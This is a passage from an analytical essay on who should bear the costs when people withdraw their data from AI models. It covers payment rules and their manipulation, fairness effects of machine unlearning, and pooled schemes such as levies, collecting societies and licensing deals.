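The developer would have to ask people what staying costs them, and they may not tell the truth. Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, study a market in which sellers report the cost of sharing their data and the market sets how much to take from each. They show that paying people their leave-one-out or Shapley value rewards false reports. In a simulation with one buyer and three sellers, a seller whose true cost was 5 did best by reporting 9 under leave-one-out payments and 8 under Shapley payments. The overall loss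 to the market was modest, about 2 percent under leave-one-out and 8 percent under Shapley.

Under leave-one-out, a seller profits by overstating its costs because other sellers make up for the data it no longer supplies. If C overstates its costs, the developer takes less data from C and more from A and B. Their extra data keeps up the model's quality, so C's payment, which is the difference in value between this model and one built without C, falls only slightly. C's own costs fall by more. The leave-one-out formula ignores what the extra data costs A and B.

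Fan and colleagues recommend two older payment rules that remove sellers' incentive to lie about their costs. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule pays each seller the difference their presence makes to everyone else, after subtracting the other sellers' costs. The Myerson rule pays the reported cost plus a margin. When a seller's data is either in or out, the Myerson payment equals the highest cost they could have reported and still been chosen. The seller's report then affects whether the developer takes the data, but not the price, so exaggerating can't raise the payment and may lose the seller a profitable sale.

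When erasure is worth 30 each to A and B, and C doesn't want to leave, the developer keeps either A or B. If it keeps A, both rules pay A 30, because without A it would have had to keep B at a cost of 30. When erasure is worth 5 each to A and B and 25 to C, everyone stays, and the VCG payments are 20, 20 and 30, the same as the leave-one-out values. These payments add up to 70, so truthful prices can leave part of the total undivided, which the balance condition forbids.

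The paper proves that the Myerson rule is the cheapest truthful rule under which no seller loses money, and that the two rules are the same when there are no limits on how much the market can take from each seller. But both results assume that everyone knows what the data is worth to the buyers. If buyers also keep this private, no rule can at once make everyone report truthfully, leave nobody worse off for taking part, avoid an outside subsidy and always reach the best outcome. This applies to the speech model, whose users pay nothing and so reveal little about what it is worth to them.

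### Copies and other ways to shift credit

Participants can easily exploit the Shapley value by copying their data. If A sends in the same recordings again under another name, the model is no better, but the calculation now has four participants, two of which are A.

| Shapley value | A | A's copy | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 41.67 | none | 41.67 | 26.67 |
| After copying | 24.17 | 24.17 | 34.17 | 27.50 |

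A's two identities collect 48.33 between them, a gain of 6.67. B loses 7.50, of which 6.67 goes to A and 0.83 to C. If a stranger had made the copy, the stranger would get 24.17 and A would lose 17.50. Leave-one-out errs in the other direction, giving nothing to either the original or the copy because each can stand in for the other. A developer can search for exact duplicates, but speech is easy to alter slightly, and it may be hard to tell a disguised copy from a second speaker with a similar voice.

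Developers can also shift credit. Because retraining a large language model for every group of authors is impractical, several proposals would pay authors using attribution methods that require less computation and estimate how strongly each training example influenced a particular output. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can lower these payments with ordinary training steps, without altering the authors' data or knowing which attribution method is used.

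Researchers trained a small language model on 20 out-of-copyright books and treated 15 of them as books whose authors had to be paid. The attribution methods they tested compare how an output and a training example would each change the model's parameters. An example that the model has already learned well would change them only a little, so further training on the paid books lowered their authors' credit. Running machine unlearning on the other five books increased the change they would cause, which raised their credit. The paid authors' share of each dollar fell from 72 cents to 26 under one method, TRAK, and from 72 cents to 60 under another, LoGra.

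Keating and colleagues argue that the developer still gets the value of the authors' work. An AI judge's success rate at recognising which book the model's text resembled rose from 67 to 82 percent. But the model's accuracy at predicting the next piece of the authors' text fell from 68 to 48 percent, which a commercial developer would hardly accept. The milder attack, with extra training and no unlearning, reduced accuracy less, but it lowered the TRAK payments by only 9 percent. The result is still awkward for anyone who hopes to combine payment by contribution with a right to removal, because the tools that remove data from a model can also change who gets paid for the data that remains.

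A fixed payment is harder to manipulate. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical writing assistant that pays a licence fee for all its training text, plus a very small payment whenever a suggestion closely resembles a rare creative element in someone's work. The fee is somewhat less precise about who contributed what, but it provides income that doesn't depend on the attribution method.

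### What counts as worth

Once someone has decided what the total is, the four conditions determine how to divide it. Ghorbani and Zou stress that data has value only relative to a particular learning algorithm, performance score and set of other data. Someone has to choose all three, and those choices can matter more than the rule for dividing the total.

In the speech example, worth means the benefit to users. If it meant the developer's revenue, every share would be zero, because the model is free. Many experiments measure worth by accuracy instead. An improvement from 60 to 61 percent then counts the same as one from 98 to 99, although the second may make a medical model safe to use.

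The division also depends on who counts as a participant. Without a developer there would be no model, so the developer could reasonably claim a share. If the developer is a fourth participant and no group is worth anything without it, the Shapley value gives the developer 60.83, A and B 17.50 each and C 14.17. The contributors' combined share falls from 110 to 49.17, although what their recordings do has not changed. Contributors could answer that another company could have built the same model, so they have no reason to reward this developer for being indispensable, and both sides could cite the same four conditions in support of their position.

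The score also determines whose benefit counts. When C leaves, majority-dialect users lose 6 and minority-dialect users lose 24, so a developer that tested the model only on majority speech would put C's leave-one-out value at 6 instead of 30. Giving minority-dialect speakers extra weight would raise C's share, but the money would go to C, not the speakers.

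## The view that the worst-hit group comes first

Charging the developer, charging C, paying C and sharing credit among contributors all divide costs or credit among the people who made the speech model. They leave out the ten minority-dialect users, who lose 24 of the 30 when C leaves. People who hold this view put those users first and say that a removal should trigger a repair for the group that loses most, whoever pays for it.

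That group's loss is easy to miss because the average loss from C's departure across all 100 users is only 0.3. A developer that counted only the majority users' loss of 6 would decide that new recordings of the minority dialect weren't worth spending 12 on. If it counted everyone's loss, it would see that the recordings would recover 30.

Better measurement would fix that mistake, and anyone who wants the largest total would agree. But this view would also protect the ten minority-dialect users when helping others would produce a larger total. Suppose the developer has only 12 to spend. It can buy the new recordings, which restore 2.4 to each minority-dialect user and about 0.07 to each majority user, for a total of 30. Or it can pay for an improvement worth 0.4 to each of the 90 majority users, for a total of 36.

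### Why a small group's loss might count for more

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued against adding up small benefits in this way in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagined a technician trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a football match. Scanlon held that the station must free him however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his. In the speech model, the strongest complaint against buying the improvement is a loss of 2.4, and the strongest complaint against buying the recordings is a missed gain of 0.4.

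A bad speech app is far less serious than torture, though, and the argument weakens as the two complaints get closer in size. If the model had nine million majority users, the improvement would be worth 3.6 million in total, and few people would give that up to spare ten others a loss of 2.4 each.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a more flexible position in his lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991). On what he called the priority view, benefits matter more the worse off the people who receive them are, but benefits to different people can still be added together. If a unit of benefit to the ten counts 1.25 times as much as a unit to anyone else, the recordings and the improvement score the same, and any higher weight favours the recordings. If it counts double, the recordings score 54 against 36. With nine million majority users, the improvement scores far higher unless the weight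 is enormous. John Rawls gave the worst off something closer to absolute priority in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but he was writing about the basic institutions of a society, not about single products.

Parfit and Rawls were concerned with people who are badly off, who may not be the people a removal hits hardest. If the ten were well-paid surgeons who used the model for dictation, they would still be the worst-hit group, but they would get nothing extra under a rule that favors the worse off. Speakers of a third dialect, which the model never understood, lose nothing when C leaves. But they are worse served than the ten ever were, so under Parfit's view the 12 might well go to them.

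The best defence of starting with the worst-hit group is practical. The developer is retraining anyway, it can measure which group is losing, and people have come to rely on the service. These reasons justify a duty to check for harm after a removal and repair it, but they don't justify ignoring groups the model served poorly from the start.

### Data that a community holds together

Indigenous and language communities have a further reason to want a say, which doesn't depend on how much any one member loses. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe, gave blood samples to Arizona State University researchers for work on diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 and return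 the samples. The research concerned the whole tribe, including members who had given no blood, so individual consent could never have covered it.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, set out a general answer in 2019 with its CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, takes a similar approach. It regards itself as the guardian rather than the owner of its recordings, and its licence requires that benefits go back to the people the recordings came from.

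If speakers of the minority dialect had this kind of authority, the developer would have to negotiate with them about who makes new recordings and on what terms. They might decide the company shouldn't have their dialect at all. Buying recordings from a few willing speakers would then override their decision instead of repairing their loss.

The community could use the same authority against C, refusing to let C withdraw because the others need the recordings. The GDPR would not allow this, since the right to erasure belongs to the individual, and there are strong reasons to keep it that way. In a small community, someone hiding from a violent former partner may find the partner's relatives on the committee that decides. Collective authority is easier to accept over how a developer uses a dataset or makes up for a loss than over whether one member may withdraw.

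### Who asks for removal

Withdrawals spread evenly over a large dataset should have little effect on any one group. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports that randomly removing up to a fifth of the data in three datasets had no clear effect on fairness. The worry is that some groups ask to withdraw their data more often than others, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears.

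Zhang and colleagues write that wealthy and highly educated people are more likely to ask for removal. *Group-Robust Machine Unlearning* credits them with finding this, but Zhang and colleagues took it from earlier research and did not test it. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (Orsingher, De Min and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that people value privacy differently depending on their economic status, education and where they live. But people can care a lot about privacy without knowing they have a right to erasure or having the time to use it.

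Data on actual requests comes from Google, which has had to consider Europeans' requests to remove search results about them since a 2014 court ruling. In a 2019 study, Theo Bertram and colleagues reported that 44.4 percent of the requests about news sites concerned crime or professional wrongdoing. This figure is better evidence of what people want hidden than of which groups they belong to.

If well-off people do ask more often, the group that withdraws most will often have little claim to priority. Withdrawal rates matter little for very small groups, because a single request can remove every recording of a dialect if one contributor supplied them all.

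### How much a group loses when its data goes

The clearest evidence comes from *Group-Robust Machine Unlearning*, in which researchers trained image classifiers on three datasets, removed half the photos of one group and retrained from the same starting point. The classifiers had to identify blond people in celebrity portraits, distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and judge people's ages from their faces. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

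| | Group before removal | Group after retraining | Group after reweighted retraining | Everyone, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 40.6 | 34.4 | 41.3 | 95.9 and 95.9 |
| Waterbirds pictured on land | 56.6 | 49.4 | 51.6 | 87.7 and 86.5 |
| African Americans aged 20 to 29 | 71.2 | 58.7 | 69.6 | 57.2 and 56.5 |

Overall accuracy on the portraits did not change, while accuracy on blond men fell by 6.2 points, so a developer watching only the average would have concluded that the removal was harmless. Group size matters too. When the researchers removed most photos of both blond men and women who weren't blond, the women's share of the data fell from 44 percent to 7 percent, and accuracy on them hardly changed. The blond men's share fell from 0.8 percent to 0.1 percent, and accuracy on them fell by about 20 points.

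These losses are unavoidable in the usual sense, because they remain after full retraining, but reweighting repairs much of the damage without new data. It raises the odds of picking a photo from the depleted group during training until the group appears as often as it did before the removal. If half the group's photos are gone, each remaining one appears about twice as often. Reweighting recovered the whole loss for blond men and 10.9 of the 12.5 points lost for the African American group, but only 2.2 of the 7.2 lost for the waterbirds. The waterbird group originally had only about fifty photos, and the researchers think the model memorised the few that were left.

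So part of the loss that looks unavoidable comes from choosing to retrain exactly as before. Approximate methods can add a further, avoidable loss. Two of the four that the researchers tried left accuracy on blond men at about 30.5%, some four points below plain retraining, although one of these results varied greatly between runs. The researchers' own method, combined with reweighting, came within about a point of reweighted retraining on the portraits and faces, using a third as many passes through the data.

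The researchers also tried group-DRO, a training method that concentrates on whichever group the model currently serves worst. It chooses the parameters that make

the largest error rate of any group

as small as possible, which is close to Rawls's rule in the form of an algorithm. After the removal it brought blond men to 63.1 percent, more than 22 points above where they had started, while overall accuracy fell by less than one point. Ordinary training had cost this group far more than the removal did. On the age test, which has many more groups, the same method did worse than plain retraining for the group concerned and cut overall accuracy from 57.2 to 51.4.

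### Records and networks

Studies of tabular data, or records in rows and columns, give a more mixed picture. Zhang and colleagues trained small neural networks on American census records, a Portuguese bank's marketing data and records of criminal defendants. They then removed half of either the privileged group, such as men, or the unprivileged group, such as women. After full retraining, fairness scores changed only slightly and accuracy changed by less than 5 percent, so there was little unavoidable harm to repair.

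Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, used simpler models on the census and defendant records and on a survey of high school students, with race as the sensitive attribute. They measured how much the rates of correct and mistaken positive predictions differ between groups. On the census records, deleting only minority records with ordinary unlearning methods narrowed that gap. They suggest that the deleted records may have been outliers. Minority records were a tenth of that dataset, so the largest deletion removed practically all of them, and the model's performance fell drastically.

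A smaller gap therefore does not always mean that the worst-hit group is better off. With C's recordings, a minority-dialect user of the speech model gets 2.6 and a majority user gets about 0.93, perhaps because other products already understand majority speakers. The gap is 1.67. After C leaves, they get 0.2 and 0.87, and the gap falls to 0.67. A fairness score based on the gap would improve when C leaves, although every user is worse off. Parfit called this general problem the levelling-down objection. If only equality matters, a change can count as progress even if it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Protecting a group therefore requires looking at how well the model serves that group, as well as at the gap.

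The evidence on sharding also conflicts. When Zhang and colleagues put the people most likely to withdraw in the same shards, they got the best result on one fairness measure in nine of ten comparisons with SISA. But Oesterling and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Koch and Soll that SISA comes at the expense of minority classes. In their own tests, SISA sometimes produced larger gaps than retraining, which is avoidable harm. Bourtoule and colleagues give a likely reason, which is that accuracy on complex tasks falls further when each shard holds fewer examples of each class. A group with fifty photos spread across ten shards has about five in each, so it may get a worse model before anybody withdraws.

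Networks of people seem more vulnerable. A graph model bases its predictions about a person partly on the people they are linked to, so a pattern in one person's data spreads to their neighbours. In *Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing*, Liu, Poduval and colleagues (2025) deleted people and links from six such networks and measured the percentage-point gap between two groups in how often they got a favourable prediction.

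| Network | Before removal | Retrained, 5% removed | Retrained, 20% removed | Their fair method, 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 36.7 | 19.8 | 40.5 | 3.9 |
| Credit | 11.5 | 16.8 | 21.3 | 1.5 |
| Pokec-n | 7.8 | 12.3 | 31.5 | 3.2 |

The gap remains after full retraining, so a developer can't avoid it by retraining in the ordinary way. However, the results for 20 percent varied between runs by 17 to 27 points, and on the German data a small removal nearly halved the gap. The results suggest a trend, but the individual numbers are not very reliable.

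The fair method adds a penalty for the gap between groups during retraining, first within each part of the network and then across the whole. On the Pokec-n network, it lowered overall accuracy from 63.6 to 59.1 percent. Liu and colleagues measure overall accuracy and gaps, so their results don't show whether a smaller gap came from helping the disadvantaged group or mostly from making the other group worse off.

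### False associations in larger models

Removing people's data can also teach a model something untrue about a group. Orsingher and colleagues built a test for this called FAIRGET, with 4,000 fictitious people, 40,000 artificial portraits and about 225,000 questions and answers on topics such as jobs, politics and income. They balanced the attributes so that, for example, men were about as likely as women to be right-wing. They trained two models that handle both images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Idefics3-8B, on half of these people, and then removed half the members of one group. They then asked the models about the 2,000 people whose faces the models had never seen, and measured how much the answers depended on a visible trait such as gender, with zero meaning no dependence.

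| Model and group removed | Original | Retrained | SimNPO | FAUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, right-wing men | 4.25 | 30.42 | 6.61 | 0.18 |
| Qwen, adults with low net worth | 4.35 | 17.65 | 7.30 | 7.10 |
| Idefics, right-wing men | 7.08 | 22.00 | 25.19 | 1.02 |
| Idefics, adults with low net worth | 0.78 | 12.99 | 4.90 | 6.35 |

Retraining made the bias much worse in every case. With half the right-wing men gone, the remaining data suggests that men are seldom right-wing, and a model trained on it learns that pattern, so plain retraining cannot avoid the harm.

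SimNPO is a leading unlearning method for language models, and FAUN is the team's own. FAUN computes an average internal signal for each person the model has to forget, then removes the parts these signals have in common, on the assumption that those parts represent the people's group. While the model trains on questions about people who are staying, FAUN adds one of the resulting signals and trains the model to answer as if it weren't there. Without the removal step, the score for right-wing men on Qwen was 23.32. FAUN doesn't require information about who belongs to which group, which is a practical advantage over reweighting.

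The two scores compared in the paper's summary, 6.35 for FAUN and 25.19 for SimNPO, come from different groups. When both methods are compared on the same group, FAUN did far better on right-wing men and SimNPO slightly better on poorer adults with Idefics. Neither method removed the data's influence as thoroughly as retraining. After the right-wing men's data was removed, Qwen still answered 35 percent of questions about them correctly with FAUN and 43 percent with SimNPO, compared with 17 percent after retraining. Some of the methods' fairness may therefore depend on information that should have been removed. FAUN also lowered the model's accuracy on the people who stayed by about ten points.

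If exact unlearning means matching a model retrained without the withdrawn data and with no other change, a model with much less bias does not meet the standard. The developer can instead retrain without the withdrawn data while also correcting the bias, then judge methods that need less computation against that model. *Group-Robust Machine Unlearning* does this with reweighted retraining. The correction reduces bias without bringing back anything from the people who left, because it uses only the remaining data.

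Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, report more dramatic results, but they did not remove any training data. They used CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, to sort celebrity photos into young women, young men, old women and old men. When they disabled the "young woman" caption, accuracy on old women rose by 61 to 71 points because the most common wrong answer was no longer available, and most young women were classified as old women. They also had no retrained model for comparison. The study is a good warning about developers who respond to a complaint by blocking a category, but it doesn't show what happens when people withdraw their photos.

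### Comparing the repairs

Reweighting is the cheapest repair, and a developer that is retraining anyway has little reason not to try it. But it fails when the group has too little data left, which is when the group most needs a repair. Once C's recordings are gone, for example, the developer of the speech model has no minority speech left to show the model more often.

Fairness constraints have the same weakness. Oesterling and colleagues train a model to minimise

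ordinary error + γ × (average score difference)²,

where the difference is between people from different groups who had the same true outcome, and γ sets how much fairness counts. Their method updates the model in one step when someone leaves, 2 to 20 times faster than retraining, and it kept the gap smaller than the ordinary methods did. But its results became erratic when the minority had almost vanished from the data, because the penalty needs enough members of both groups to estimate the difference. A strict constraint on the speech model would be worse than erratic. Without any minority recordings, the developer could equalise the benefits only by pulling each majority user down from 0.87 to 0.2. That would destroy 60 in value and do nothing for the ten.

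Both repairs usually require the developer to know who belongs to which group. Ethnicity and health are among the data that the GDPR protects most strictly, so a developer may have to collect sensitive information about people to protect them. It can limit the intrusion by asking volunteers to help test the model instead of labelling every contributor.

Choosing the right groups is also hard. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that no method for reducing bias succeeds consistently, and that the group that does badly is not always the best one to base the correction on. For example, if the minority recordings all came from old telephones, balancing the data by sound quality might help the ten more than balancing it by dialect.

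New data is the only repair that replaces what was lost. The developer should get new recordings from several speakers, so that the next departure does less damage. Someone who wants the largest total would pay up to 30 for them, and someone who counts the ten's losses double would pay up to 54. The price matters less if people outside the group pay it, but without an upper limit, the whole budget could go to a handful of users.

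When data is too expensive or doesn't exist, the group can be paid instead. If the model has one year left and new recordings would cost 40, paying each of the ten 2.4 costs 24 and leaves them, by their own valuation, as well off as before. The ten may still find money inadequate, because it doesn't help someone who relies on speech recognition because they can't use a keyboard. It also doesn't make up for the pressure to switch to the majority dialect to be understood, which is a loss to everyone who speaks the minority dialect. The developer, or whoever funds the repair, should therefore let the group choose between data and money where both are possible.

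The GDPR normally gives an organisation one month to respond to a request, with up to two more for complex or numerous ones. The developer could use that time to find new speakers. If it needs longer, it should still release the retrained model on time and pay the ten for the delay, since C's recordings can't stay in just because the replacement is late.

### When the people who leave belong to the group that loses

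C may well speak the minority dialect and have friends or relatives among the ten. If so, asking C to stay for their sake puts the burden on a member of the group that the view is supposed to protect.

A's position is much easier because B's recordings can replace A's. No one else's recordings can replace C's, but only because the developer never found a second speaker. Having so few speakers in the data makes others depend more on C staying. It also makes staying riskier for C, who may have more need to leave, because a voice in a rare dialect is easier to recognise.

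In 1994 the psychologist Amado Padilla used the phrase "cultural taxation" for the extra work that universities expect of ethnic minority academics, who may have to sit on every diversity committee because there are so few of them. Telling C to think of the other speakers imposes a similar burden, because a majority speaker with the same reasons for leaving would not be asked to do so.

C may also benefit less from withdrawing data. Researchers usually test unlearning in language models by removing the data of randomly chosen people and checking whether an attacker can still tell that the model was trained on it. Wei, Li and colleagues argue in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) that such tests understate the risk to minorities. A developer could therefore pass a standard test even if an attacker could still detect C's data.

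Oesterling and colleagues warn that when one member of a group withdraws their data, others may follow because the model gets worse for the group. That gives the developer a reason to repair the model early, while enough of the group's data remains for reweighting to work.

C's freedom to refuse does not make asking harmless. A plain statement of what the recordings do for other speakers may be useful to a contributor who is leaving on a whim, and many people would want to know. But a developer that sends such messages only to minority contributors, when they exercise a legal right, is using their neighbours' needs to save itself 12. The GDPR requires that people can withdraw consent without detriment. That would not forbid every such message, but it does suggest that the developer should first have an offer to the ten in place, so that C could leave knowing that someone else was responsible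 for them.

The case is different if all the speakers decide together that the company should not have their dialect. They have then chosen to accept the loss of 24, and they can release the developer from its duty to repair. If seven want to leave and three depend on the model, the seven can withdraw their own recordings but can't give up the three's claim. The developer would still owe the three something, and money may be the only compensation that respects the others' decision.

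## The view that the cost should be pooled

The speech model has three contributors, so its developer could negotiate with C directly. A foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data and reused for many tasks, may draw on the writing of hundreds of millions of people. Suppose one is worth 1 billion a year to its users, and 100 million people wrote its training text. An equal split would give each person 10. If it costs 20 to find one person, check their claim and pay them, handling each person separately would cost twice as much as the payments themselves.

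*No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026), a position paper on AI and copyright, calls negotiating with millions of creators "transactionally impossible". According to *Dream machine* (2026), AI companies have long used a similar argument to explain why they can't train on licensed data at all. Supporters of pooling accept that negotiating with each creator is difficult, but would have developers pay collectively. They would also spread the loss from each withdrawal over everyone who benefits from the model, as insurance spreads the cost of house fires.

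Pooling also suits the way these losses are probably distributed. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small language models on records of chess games. Models trained on only a tenth of the moves that answer a check took longer to learn to escape one. Leaving out a similar proportion of moves at random caused no delay. Scattered withdrawals may therefore do users almost no harm, while the loss of nearly all the text in one minority language could deprive them of a whole ability. Small payments from many people can cover a rare, large loss of that kind.

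### A levy on developers

In a levy scheme, the law requires developers to pay into a fund, and the fund pays contributors by a published formula. When C leaves the speech model, the developer retrains and claims the 15 from the fund. The ten minority-dialect users can claim too, either for their loss of 24 or for the 12 that new recordings cost.

Germany introduced a levy on tape recorders in 1965 because nobody could track who copied which song at home. The American fund for vaccine injuries is a closer model for the ten users, since nobody was at fault when C left. The government taxes each dose at 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents, and the fund compensates injured people, who don't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault.

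*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests a levy based on the number of non-synthetic training samples or on the profits from a model, with credits for firms that pay creators or disclose their data sources. A charge per sample falls as heavily on a university that gives its model away as on a company that sells one, but a charge on profits collects nothing from either the university or a company that runs at a loss.

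Lawmakers also have to choose which firm pays, since one company may scrape the data, another train the model and a third sell the product. A tax on the scraper may not reach the companies that profit most, while a tax on the seller only indirectly discourages the scraping.

### Collecting societies and data trusts

A collecting society manages rights for many owners. Songwriters, for example, authorise a society to license their songs, radio stations pay it one fee for the whole catalogue, and it divides the money among its members. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* proposes the same arrangement for AI, with a standard fee and royalties that could be based on Data Shapley values. The paper also proposes requiring every work to carry a machine-readable signal showing whether developers may train on it, and making whoever collects the data liable for ignoring the signal.

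Such a society could also handle withdrawals. A member who wanted to leave would tell the society once, instead of writing to dozens of developers. On a fixed date each year, the society would send every developer a list of withdrawn works, and the developers would drop them in a single retraining. The society would keep paying the member until the retraining. This suits songs and books better than voices, because the GDPR requires organisations to erase personal data without undue delay.

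In a data trust, contributors hand control of their data to trustees who have a legal duty to act in their interest. A data cooperative belongs to its members, who vote on how to run it. Either kind of organization could make decisions about removals collectively. When someone asked to leave, the trustees would estimate what other people stood to lose, and they could arrange for new data before telling the developer to retrain. At MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for health data, members vote on how to run the cooperative, but each member decides which research projects may use their own records.

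### Money set aside in advance

A developer could also put money aside when it trains the model. Since 1977, American coal companies have similarly had to post a bond before they dig, to guarantee that they will restore the land.

After C leaves, repairing the speech model costs 27, including the new recordings. Suppose ten developers have models like this one, and each has a one-in-ten chance of losing its only minority-dialect contributor in any year. If each deposits 27, they set aside 270 in total and use about 27 in an average year. If they insure one another instead, each pays 2.7 a year, plus the insurer's expenses.

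The cheaper arrangement is less reliable. In about 26% of years, two or more contributors would leave and the claims would exceed that year's premiums. A larger pool with reserves would solve this if departures were unrelated. But if a data leak frightened contributors everywhere, all ten might leave at once, and the claims would total 270.

A deposit also preserves the developer's reason to be careful. The developer gets back whatever it doesn't use, so it gains by finding a second minority speaker before C leaves. An insured developer would have less reason to do this, unless the insurer charged less for models with several speakers of each dialect or with parts that the developer could detach.

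### Modules that a contributor can switch off

Modular training makes removal itself easier. In Shi and colleagues' main results for FlexOlmo, a modular language model, the full model with seven outside modules scored 80.7 on news writing, and the public base model alone scored 76.0. These results suggest that users would probably lose about five points on news writing if the developer switched off the news module. Mathematics depends much more on the outside modules. The full model scored 48.5 and the base model 8.2.

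Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the idea to the later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. They added modules to a language model one at a time and tested it after each addition.

| Module added | Score on its own subject before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20.2 | 48.1 |
| Use of software tools | 19.9 | 45.8 |
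| Safety | 74.9 | 94.0 |

These are gains from adding a module, so they only approximate what users would lose if its owner withdrew. Most scores on other subjects changed by less than three points, although the score for general chat fell by about five when the code module was added.

Removing an owner's data is less complete in this design than in FlexOlmo. There, Shi and colleagues froze the layers that all the modules share, which keeps each owner's influence inside that owner's module. Morrison and colleagues found that freezing those layers throughout the later stages made the modules much worse, so they let each module's training change the shared layers and then averaged the results. Switching a module off would therefore leave traces of its data in the shared layers.

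Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, show how a developer can take one module back out of an average. With D modules, the new value of each shared parameter is

(D × old average − departing module's value) / (D − 1).

If four modules have values of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the model uses their average, 5. When the owner of the last module leaves, the model uses the average of the other three, (20 − 8) / 3 = 4. The component that chooses between modules comes from a formula based on running totals, so the developer can subtract the departing module's part and solve the formula again. For an exact result, the developer would also have to recalculate the other modules' totals, because they were calculated using shared layers that included the departing module.

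*EMO* (2026) instead lets modules form around subjects on their own while the whole model trains on all the data. A developer could switch off the gambling modules in an app for children, but that would not remove any one contributor's influence, because their text may have affected every module.

Modules also need far more data than one person can supply. Each outside module in FlexOlmo trained on 50 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Someone who had published a million words would supply less than a thirty-thousandth of that. A collecting society could own a module, though, and retrain it every year without the data of members who had left. Each retraining would use about a twentieth as many tokens as the base model needed.

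The people pooling is mainly meant to help gain the least from this design. Developers scrape their text from the web and put it in the base model, which they can't switch off without losing everything else. Even when a module holds the withdrawn data, switching it off saves only the cost of retraining. If C's recordings had their own module, the developer would save 15, but the users would still lose 30.

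### What existing schemes pay for

The largest payment so far comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which three authors sued the AI company Anthropic for downloading pirated books. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports that a judge had ruled that companies may train on books they bought legally but not on pirated ones. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

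The official Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Site scheduled the first payments for the week of 23 November, at about 70% of each award. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) puts this instalment at $2,203.56 a book for nearly 450,000 works, out of a total of about $3,000 each. The money pays for past copying and does not license future use. The settlement does not require Anthropic to retrain any model.

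Licensing deals pay for continued use, but they mostly pay companies that hold other people's work. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) cites 2024 reports that the discussion site Reddit had earned $203 million by licensing its data and had signed a $60 million deal with Google. The people who wrote the posts received none of this money. The AI company Stability AI has agreements with the record labels Universal and Warner, which pass money to musicians through their usual royalty systems. *Dream machine* notes that the terms for individual creators are still unsettled.

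Two image libraries pay contributors directly. Shutterstock's Contributor Fund gives photographers a share of its income from AI. Adobe pays a bonus to people whose stock images helped train its Firefly image generator and sets the amount itself.

Collecting societies have started to offer licences too. GEMA, the German music society, proposed in 2024 that developers of music generators pay 30% of their net income, and its Swedish counterpart STIM launched a licence for AI training in 2025. Some governments are considering compulsory schemes. In December 2025 a committee of India's commerce ministry proposed that developers could train on any work they had lawful access to. Creators would not be able to refuse, but developers would pay them royalties through a single national body.

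| Scheme | Who gets the money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic settlement | Authors and publishers | Past use |
| Reddit's licences | Reddit | Continued use |
| Stability AI's music deals | Labels, and musicians through them | Continued use |
| Shutterstock's Contributor Fund | Photographers and other contributors | Continued use |
| Adobe's Firefly bonus | Stock contributors | Past use |
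| GEMA and STIM licences | Songwriters and music publishers | Continued use |
| Indian proposal | Creators, through a national body | Continued use |

None of these schemes pays users when a withdrawal makes a model worse. If the speech model came under any of them, the ten would receive nothing when C left.

### When a pool pays too little

A pool keeps its running costs low by paying standard rates, and a developer would like those rates to be as low as possible. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models*, argue that low pay eventually hurts developers too. In their model, sellers know what their data would add to each buyer's language model and set the price that earns them most. That price always equals the most that one of the buyers is willing and able to pay. A seller who gets less than this fair price becomes less likely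 to sell again. In the simplest version of the model, the chance that a seller stays is the price paid divided by the fair price.

Suppose a seller's data is worth 2 to a buyer in each period and the buyer can afford only 1, so the fair price is 1. If the buyer counts each future period at 95% of the one before, paying a price p brings an expected total gain of

(2 − p) / (1 − 0.95p).

The buyer gains 20 at the fair price, but only about 2.9 at half that price and 2.1 at a tenth of it, because the buyer gets one bargain and the seller then almost certainly leaves.

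Zhang, Li and colleagues also simulated two buyers and ten sellers over 100 rounds. When buyers paid a tenth of the data's average value, so many sellers left that even the richer buyer ran short of data. Fair prices gave sellers the highest profits and the richer buyer the greatest long-run benefit, though the poorer buyer did worse at first.

Much of this follows from the assumption that underpaid sellers leave and don't come back. The proof also works only if the buyer keeps some of the gain. If a lone buyer could afford the data's full value, the fair price would equal that value, leaving the buyer with no gain to lose by driving the seller away.

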